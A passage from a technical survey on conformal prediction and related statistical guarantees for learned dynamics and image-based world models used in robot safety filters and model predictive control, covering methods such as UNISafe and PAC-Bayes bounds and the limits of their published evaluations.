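| Conformal Policy Control | A safe starting policy and the probabilities of all policies used | The average over decisions, apart from the stability term | Stays close to the safe policy when data are scarce |

Updating in episodes is the most practical choice for a learned dynamics model inside a smooth controller, because engineers can calibrate on whole runs without estimating a density ratio. They still need a credible value for κ, which they can't get from one controller's runs because κ describes what happens when the controller changes. They can estimate it in a simulator by running the controller with several margins from the same starting states, if the simulator reproduces the model's real errors.

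## Do the methods carry over to world models learned from images?

Conformal calibration works with any score, so engineers can apply it to models that predict from camera images, and the coverage proof stays the same. But these models describe a scene with learned numbers that have no physical meaning, so a bound on the error in those numbers may not reflect what makes an action dangerous.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera instead of a position sensor. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to driving. A world model therefore starts with an encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers z, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and the control input:

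ẑ(k+1) = f̂(z(k), u(k)).

To look further ahead, the planner feeds each predicted latent back into f̂, because the future images don't exist yet.

The residual z − ẑ has no physical unit. Doubling every latent value and adjusting the networks to match would double the residual without changing what the model predicts about the world. A planner also can't subtract a latent error of 2.0 from a clearance of half a metre.

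No one can measure the true latent, so the residual compares the predicted latent with the encoder's output for the next image, which is itself an estimate. In Dreamer, a widely used world model, the encoder receives the predicted latent along with the image, so a wrong prediction can influence the value it is checked against.

### Converting latents into metres

One solution is to calibrate after translating the prediction back into physical quantities. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for vehicles that park using images. An extra network, trained on recorded positions, converts predicted latents into the vehicle's movement. Calibrating on each run's largest scaled error gives a tube in metres and degrees. Another network marks obstacles in the current image. The planner keeps only the part of a plan from which the vehicle can still stop safely, wherever it is in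 the tube.

In 288 simulated trials, parking succeeded in 84.4% of car trials, 82.3% of tractor-trailer trials and 99.0% of trials in a photorealistic environment, with no violations. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. Zero violations in 288 independent trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The tube covers errors in predicted movement but not in the obstacle map. The coverage guarantee also applies only to a single plan exchangeable with the calibration runs, not to all the candidates a planner compares, so the selection problem from the previous section remains.

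Some dangers, such as a tower of blocks toppling, are hard to express in metres. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do the whole calculation in the latent space. They train a classifier to recognise unsafe latents, calibrate ellipsoids for the one-step latent error, and plan with the same tube method as CP-SLS-MPC. In one simulated task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The gripper stayed below the limit in 94% of about 35 runs, compared with 31% for the same planner without tubes. The theorem covers the tube but not the classifier, and it assumes that errors under the new controller are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

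### UNISafe: avoiding what the model doesn't know

A world model can predict a harmless outcome for an action that its training data don't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model of a simulated car, trained on data that never include a certain failure region. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A safety filter trained on such predictions wrongly classifies the region as safe.

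Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. A separate ensemble of networks predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent, and the score is

H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of their separate H,

where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. The score is zero when all the networks agree. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that every network expects, which leaves their disagreement.

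The conformal step sets the threshold above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. It takes the 95% quantile of the disagreement within each calibration trajectory, then computes the usual 95% conformal threshold over these values. With probability at least 95%, a new trajectory from the same distribution has at most 5% of its transitions flagged. Like the pedestrian detector of Contreras and colleagues, UNISafe is guaranteed only to limit false alarms.

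The filter must also act before a failure becomes unavoidable. Let ℓ(z) be a margin that is negative when a classifier recognises a failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The safety value V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(ẑ′)},

where ẑ′ is the predicted next latent. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. UNISafe approximates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, and it switches to a learned fallback policy when the proposed action leads to a value near or below zero.

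The filter's accuracy depends on the threshold. In a test with the simulated car, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 0.94 with the calibrated threshold. It fell to 0.71 when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3 and to 0.90 when they lowered it by the same amount.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row below covers 1,000 starting positions.

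| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with simple ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The simple variance doesn't separate uncertainty from limited data from inherent randomness. Using it led to slightly fewer failures but left many runs unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe, 8% still failed, compared with 82% for a filter that covered only known failures.

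Seo and colleagues describe their statistical assurance as "component-level". It covers only the detector of unfamiliar transitions. The robot's safety also depends on the failure classifier, the world model and the learned value V, none of which has a guarantee. They add that a prediction can be wrong even for a familiar transition.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested that last weakness in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. All the networks had learned from runs at normal speed, so they predicted normal movement, and more such runs would only make them agree more closely.

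Cao and Bansal use the observed error instead. After each step, they measure the distance between the predicted latent and the latent inferred from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) turns recent distances into a radius q. The filter then searches within q of the next predicted latent for the lowest safety value and switches to the fallback policy if that value is too low. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

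A cap on the radius keeps the search away from latents that don't correspond to any real scene. Cao and Bansal set the cap by conformal calibration on whole trajectories, which gave values of 2.0 in a simulation and 4.5 on a real robot. Since latent errors have no unit, these values don't show which model was more accurate.

The formal guarantee is loose. With the simulation settings, it bounds the fraction of T steps in which the error exceeds the radius at 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T, or 38.5% for 200 steps, with 95% probability. On the real robot, the bound is 0.45 + 17/T and holds with only 75% probability. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, and the filter's own recovery actions can violate this. The method can respond to ice only after the car has begun to slide. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it is reactive and doesn't formally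 guarantee safety.

One experiment compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded successes and failures to measure how many failures each filter would prevent.

- In familiar conditions, all four prevented many failures.
- When a sudden jerk threw the tomato, the new method and UNISafe still prevented many. LatentSafe, which doesn't adapt, and ACoFi, which adapts to inconsistencies in its own safety values, mostly failed.
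- When the images arrived ten steps late, the best rival prevented half as many failures as the new method.

In the last test, the fault was in the images rather than the dynamics. The gap between the predicted and inferred latents widens with either kind of fault, so it is useful for detecting faults but does not measure model error alone. The method took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the methods it was compared with, but fast enough for the robot's 15 steps per second.

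In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images. But it often stalled without finishing, and the new method completed the task most often.

### When the latent leaves out the danger

Measuring latent error doesn't help if the latent state lacks the information that safety depends on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With an ordinary camera, which can't measure temperature, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

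Using the infrared camera only during training solved part of the problem. A model that received only ordinary images, but had learned to reconstruct infrared ones as well, lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting cools the wax. It still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

Their second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the robot had to avoid spilling. A spill is visible on camera, but predicting one requires knowing what is in the bottle, which the camera can't show. The camera-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model with a touch sensor made that mistake once in 50 trials.

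Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then calibrated each filter on 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through at most 12% of them. Each filter blocks a movement when the predicted probability of failure reaches the conformal threshold.

| Sensors | Threshold | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

After calibration, both filters had the same spill rate, close to the target. But the camera-only filter did this by blocking nearly everything, and it allowed pouring from an empty bottle barely more often than from a full one. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent, a filter must treat an action the same way in both, so a threshold strict enough to block the action in the unsafe situation also blocks it in the safe one.

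In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) turn this argument into a measurement. They divide latents and actions into cells of similar cases and measure the overlap, which is the share of all safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe transition must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. For example, if a cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe transition, the filter must refuse all nine safe ones.

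They tested three latent representations on a simulated ball that rolls through a maze past a block. The planner's latent came from a world model trained without safety labels. The joint latent came from the same model with safety labels added to its training, and the safety latent came from a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration limited every filter to accepting about 2% of unsafe actions.

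| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Joint | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached 72% of goals without a filter, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. With the safety latent, it reached as many goals, and collisions fell to 7%.

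The fourth column shows that a filter can meet an average guarantee and still miss one kind of danger. All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, yet the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

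The refusal rates depend on whether the classifier can learn to use the information in a latent, as well as on what information is missing. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and block, more than it did with the safety latent. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Mootz and colleagues studied only one environment and one world model, and their guarantee covers the random actions in the recorded data, not those a planner would choose.

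### Diffusion and video models

A diffusion model generates a prediction by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal ideas to diffusion models that generate a whole trajectory of states and actions at once. Its method, PlanCP, adds a smooth version of the 90% quantile of the trajectory errors to the training loss, which discourages large errors. This quantile is computed from the training data, so it gives no guarantee for new trajectories.

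After training, PlanCP calibrates an interval for a plan's total reward, not its states, so a controller can't use the interval to avoid obstacles. The formula gives an interval from roughly the 10% to the 90% quantile of the rewards, which covers about 80% of them instead of the stated 90%. In simulated mazes and movement tasks, PlanCP raised average rewards slightly and narrowed the interval in six of nine cases.

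Video world models use similar diffusion techniques to generate future camera frames. They often have billions of parameters, which makes ensembles too expensive. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead attach a small network that estimates, for each part of a predicted frame, the probability q that its latent error is below a chosen limit. They train it with a proper scoring rule, such as the squared difference between q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the error was below the limit and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

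(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at q = p.

The method maps the untrustworthy parts of each frame, such as a gripper that the model has drawn in the wrong place. In tests with a real robot arm, it also detected unfamiliar scenes and actions. But like the pinball loss, a scoring rule gives correct probabilities only with enough data and successful training. A conformal step could add a finite-sample guarantee, and each separate recording would count as roughly one calibration point.

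## How are the intervals tested, and how do they compare with other methods?

Researchers evaluate prediction intervals with several metrics. An interval can score well on any one of them and still be unsafe or too wide for a controller to use.

### Measures for the interval

Empirical coverage is the fraction of n test outcomes yᵢ that fall inside their intervals, which run from lᵢ to uᵢ:

coverage = (1/n) × (number of i with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ).

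If the n test outcomes are independent and the true coverage is c, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/n). With 100 test transitions, the measured coverage of an interval whose true coverage is 90% can easily fall anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 10,000, it usually falls within about 0.6 points of 90%. Transitions from the same run are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent transitions. Singh counted 10,000 recorded time steps as 20 trajectories because they yielded only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

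Average coverage can hide regions where the intervals miss more often. With the single conformal factor that Marques and Berenson tested, the intervals covered every outcome on normal ground but as few as 62% on slippery ground. Computing coverage separately for each region reveals such differences, but each estimate then relies on fewer test cases. With 20 cases in a region, the standard error at 90% coverage is 6.7 percentage points.

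Pooled coverage can hide poor calibration in individual cases, as Singh's results show. After Singh rescaled the spread of several ensembles separately for each horizon, pooled ±1σ coverage on unseen episodes was 67% at 100 steps, close to the 68% expected for a Gaussian. But the intervals were calibrated in only 72 of 180 individual checks, each for one held-out stretch at one horizon.

The average interval width, (1/n) Σ(uᵢ − lᵢ), is infinite if even one interval is infinite, while the median width stays finite even if 40% of them are. In several dimensions, volume replaces width and can make small differences look large. For example, lengthening every side of a twelve-dimensional box by 10% roughly triples its volume.

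The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, give it as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. Lower scores are better. With α = 0.1, an outcome 1 cm outside the interval adds 20 cm to the score. The expected score is lowest when l and u are the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For the robot that drives on carpet and tile, the fixed interval of ± 3.85 cm scores 10.5 cm on average, while intervals matched to each floor score 8.3 cm, although both have 90% coverage.

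This score, where lower is better, can still rank an interval with too little coverage above one with enough. For Gaussian errors with σ = 1 cm and α = 0.1, an interval of ± 1.3 cm scores 4.42 cm and covers 81% of outcomes, while one of ± 2.1 cm scores 4.46 cm and covers 96%.

### Measures for the controller

In closed loop, where the controller acts on the intervals, the most direct measure is the violation rate, the fraction of runs that break a limit. A low rate may mean only that the task stayed far from the limits or that the robot barely moved, so researchers also report the average task cost. For example, in 1,000 simulated pendulum runs, the conformal controller of Vogel and colleagues had a 1.9% lower average cost than an earlier tube-based policy.

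Average cost can hide infeasibility, the share of states in which the controller finds no permitted plan. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) measured infeasibility on a grid of 475 starting states. The controller found a permitted plan from 407 of them with the paper's own tube and from 395 with a tube based on the union bound. If each controller's average cost included only the starts it could handle, the union-bound average would leave out 12 more starts than the other average, and those 12 are probably among the hardest.

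### Testing the two kinds of guarantee

Researchers test a marginal guarantee by redrawing the calibration set many times, measuring the coverage each time and averaging the results. Coverage of 85% or 92% with a single calibration set neither disproves nor confirms a marginal guarantee of 90%.

The engineer can use the same repeated draws to test calibration-conditional coverage. To do this, the engineer plots the coverages in a histogram instead of averaging them, and checks that no more than a fraction β fall below the target.

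Huang and colleagues tested the reachable tubes of CDDR by drawing 1,000 calibration sets of 100 runs each and checking every threshold on the same million new runs. The target was 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With Vovk's exact rule, which uses the second largest of the 100 scores, coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of the draws, as the theory predicts. With the ordinary conformal threshold, the fifth largest score, it fell below 95% in 44.2%. Average coverage is at least 95% under both rules, so the difference is visible only in the histogram of coverage across draws.

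The test set has to be large. If Huang and colleagues had tested each threshold on only 100 new runs, sampling error would have added a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, about as much as the real variation between thresholds. A laboratory with one robot can't collect 1,000 separate calibration sets. It can split one log repeatedly, but this mainly checks the software, because every split comes from the same days and the same floor.

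### One failure in a million

Suppose an engineer wants an interval that misses one outcome in a million. The minimum calibration size, (1 − α)/α, is then 999,999 scores, and the threshold is the largest of them. If each score comes from a one-minute run, collecting them takes almost two years of continuous operation. This gives only marginal coverage, which is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the interval from the set actually collected meets the target, the engineer needs about three million scores.

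Testing a finished controller takes just as much data. If runs fail independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, n runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, 100 safe runs for each kind of noise leave room for a failure rate of 3%. A single failure in 100 runs raises the upper limit to 4.7%.

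Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, seem to avoid this limit. They tune a warning system on only about 1/ε recorded dangerous situations so that it misses at most a fraction ε of new ones. Thirty examples are enough for a 5% miss rate. Yet if a fixed warning system detected all 30 dangerous situations in a test, we could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 10%.

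The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. The threshold is set by the calibration example that was hardest to recognise, out of 30. A new dangerous situation is missed if it is even harder to recognise, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%, on average. But the threshold from one particular set of 30 examples has a 21% chance of missing more than 5% of dangerous situations.

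Luo and colleagues argue that the guarantee suits individual drivers, who seldom face more than one potential collision, but may be less reassuring to the owner of a large fleet because failures could be correlated. A shared threshold is one source of correlation. If every car uses the same one, there is a one in five chance that the whole fleet misses more than the stated 5%.

### Gaussian processes

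The usual 95% interval of a Gaussian process is its mean plus or minus two standard deviations. As *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) notes, its coverage depends on how well the model's assumptions fit the data. For safety proofs, control researchers often use a stronger result:

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ b·σ(z) for all states and inputs z at once,

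with probability at least 1 − δ. Here f is the true function, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts. The multiplier b depends on an upper limit for the function's RKHS norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the chosen kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions defined by the kernel.)

If that limit is correct, the bound offers more than conformal prediction can, because it holds at every state and input, including those the planner selects, and remains valid when the controller changes. This relies on assuming that f doesn't change too abruptly, as it might at an unexpected spot of oil. The bound covers only f, so the planner must also allow for random noise in the outcome.

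Engineers rarely know the limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the assumption of a known limit "a severe limitation" and concludes that algorithms relying on this assumption can't currently ensure safety in practice. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from how fast the approximation error falls as the number of samples grows. But the method needs noise-free samples, which a robot's sensors don't provide.

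The choice of error bound also affects how often a controller succeeds. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tested one safe controller with several bounds, and it succeeded least often with an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori.

When their assumptions hold and data are scarce, Gaussian intervals can be tighter and more stable than conformal ones. If errors are Gaussian with a known σ, the 99% interval is ± 2.58σ and needs no calibration data. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration errors. With 99, the interval's half-width is the largest absolute error, which lies between 2.2σ and 3.5σ in nine out of ten calibration sets.

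A Gaussian process can also narrow its intervals as new measurements arrive. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) reports a quadrotor test of this. Using data collected during flight cut the tracking cost by 9% and brought the quadrotor to its target region 6% sooner, but raised computing time from 51 to 89 milliseconds.

### Ensembles and conformal corrections

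Ensembles have no comparable bound, so their reliability has to be measured. Greenbury and colleagues compared ensembles of eight predictions with generative models on four simulated physical systems, including a fluid flow. They measured the average gap between nominal and actual coverage at levels from 5% to 95%. For predictions made directly from a true state, the gap was 4 to 20 percentage points for the ensembles and 2 to 28 for the generative models. The gap usually grew when the models ran on their own predictions for 100 steps. A conformal correction improved the calibration of both kinds of model.

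Greenbury and colleagues count each grid point, variable and time step separately, so even 90% coverage would not mean that 90% of predicted trajectories stay inside their intervals throughout.

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrected an ensemble of equations fitted to predator and prey populations. Two conformal methods reached the 90% coverage target. One began with wide intervals because the ensemble had little data at first and made poor forecasts.

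For Gaussian processes, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) compared uncorrected intervals with conformal and Bayesian corrections on benchmarks. The corrections improved coverage, and they widened the intervals on one data set where the originals were clearly too narrow. The conformal versions guarantee coverage only on average over data sets, so they don't give the Gaussian process a bound at every state.

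A single correction factor may not work at every prediction horizon. To get the right ±1σ coverage from the ensemble in RWM-U, the simulator for a four-legged robot, Singh had to multiply its spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Part of the problem was that the software gave every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which kept the networks' predictions close together. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33% without any calibration. Engineers should fix such faults before calibrating.

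### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation fits a set directly to sampled cases. The engineer chooses a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and finds the smallest member that contains all N samples. Discarding k samples that constrain the set makes it smaller. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, the set misses at most a fraction ε of new samples, with confidence 1 − β, if

(k+d−1 choose k) × P(B ≤ k+d−1) ≤ β,

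where B is the number of failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε.

The engineer uses the same samples to determine the set and certify it, so separate calibration data isn't needed. However, more complicated shapes need more samples. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a set with one adjustable number needs 29 samples if none are discarded. An ellipsoid in 12 dimensions has 90 adjustable numbers and needs more than 1,000.

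If the shape is already fixed and only its size can change, then d = 1 and the condition becomes P(B ≤ k) ≤ β. This is Vovk's exact rule for calibration-conditional coverage, so both methods choose the same threshold from the same scores. Dietrich and colleagues prove a closely related equivalence.

Dietrich and colleagues also compared conformal prediction with scenario optimisation on a Duffing oscillator, a simulated system with chaotic motion. They fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 samples, then used new samples to adjust its size, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. With 72,347 new samples, the two methods gave nearly identical sets, each 2.6 units of volume smaller than the original. With 1,047 new samples, the conformal set shrank by 3.2 units and the scenario set by 0.2. They conclude that scenario optimisation needs fewer samples for this kind of guarantee.

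The smaller comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two sets have different guarantees. The conformal set uses the ordinary marginal threshold, which discards 51 scores, so the set has an almost even chance of covering less than 95%. The scenario set discards 6 scores and is nearly certain to cover at least 95%. The 6 comes from a simplified formula, and the exact condition above allows 15. If both methods used the exact condition, they would return the same set from the same data.

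Engineers who only want to check a finished set can use the holdout method, which counts the new samples that fall outside the set and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. In 50 trials with 1,500 samples each, this limit averaged 2.26%, compared with 2.80% for a conformal limit based on the same count. Conformal prediction requires the engineer to choose α before seeing the data, so choosing α from the observed count requires a union bound over all possible counts.

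### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a learned predictor whose weights come from a probability distribution. The engineer chooses a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the N training cases and a posterior distribution afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the true error rate of every possible posterior is at most

training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

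where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues used this bound in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) to train networks that predict from camera images whether a robot is about to fail. The robots were a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm picking up mugs under three control policies. Missed failures and false alarms both count as errors.

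| Task | Guaranteed error rate | Error rate in simulation | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, most reliable policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, intermediate policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, least reliable policy | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds were close to the error rates in simulation, but the hardware tests were too small to check them precisely. For example, the drone predictors missed no failures, but only 11 failures occurred, so the true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

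Farid and colleagues also tested conformal prediction on a small artificial problem. A failure occurs when the sum of an observed number and a hidden one reaches a limit, and the conformal rule must predict failures from the observed number alone. They calibrated many rules on different data sets with an allowed error rate of 5%. The average error rate met this target, but many individual rules had error rates above 5%. Farid and colleagues argue that an engineer with one data set therefore can't rely on the conformal guarantee, and that a version that holds with high confidence for each data set is computationally intractable except in very simple settings.

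The criticism of marginal coverage is correct, but Vovk's exact rule easily fixes this for split conformal prediction, as the histogram from Huang and colleagues confirms. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, the rule needs 59 calibration scores, while the PAC-Bayes formula above needs about 1,500 training cases, even if the predictor makes no training errors and the posterior equals the prior.

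PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when the predictor can still change. They hold for every posterior at once, so the engineer can use the same data to train the predictor and certify it. Conformal prediction suits an already trained dynamics model better, because it requires a fixed score but places no other conditions on the model.

### What published tests leave out

Most tests of these methods use simulation, and hardware tests are small. The gimbal tests had seven runs per design, and the quadrotor tests in wind had five trials per method. Simulated closed-loop tests can be small too. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control* used 40 runs for each of three controllers and 20 for a fourth, with a target risk of 5%. Even 40 runs without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 7.2%. Comparing two controllers takes about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance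 of distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 10% at the 5% significance level.

The distribution shifts in these tests are also mostly simulated, and the researchers choose their form. Marques and Berenson made all slippery ground equally slippery, and Huang and colleagues kept the noise distribution the same whenever they tested CDDR under a new controller. On a real robot, worn tyres or a new load can change both the dynamics and the noise, by an amount nobody knows in advance.

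Many studies also don't use the intervals in a controller. Singh tested an ensemble intended for training robot policies but didn't train a policy with it, so the effect of its narrow intervals on a robot's behaviour remains unknown.
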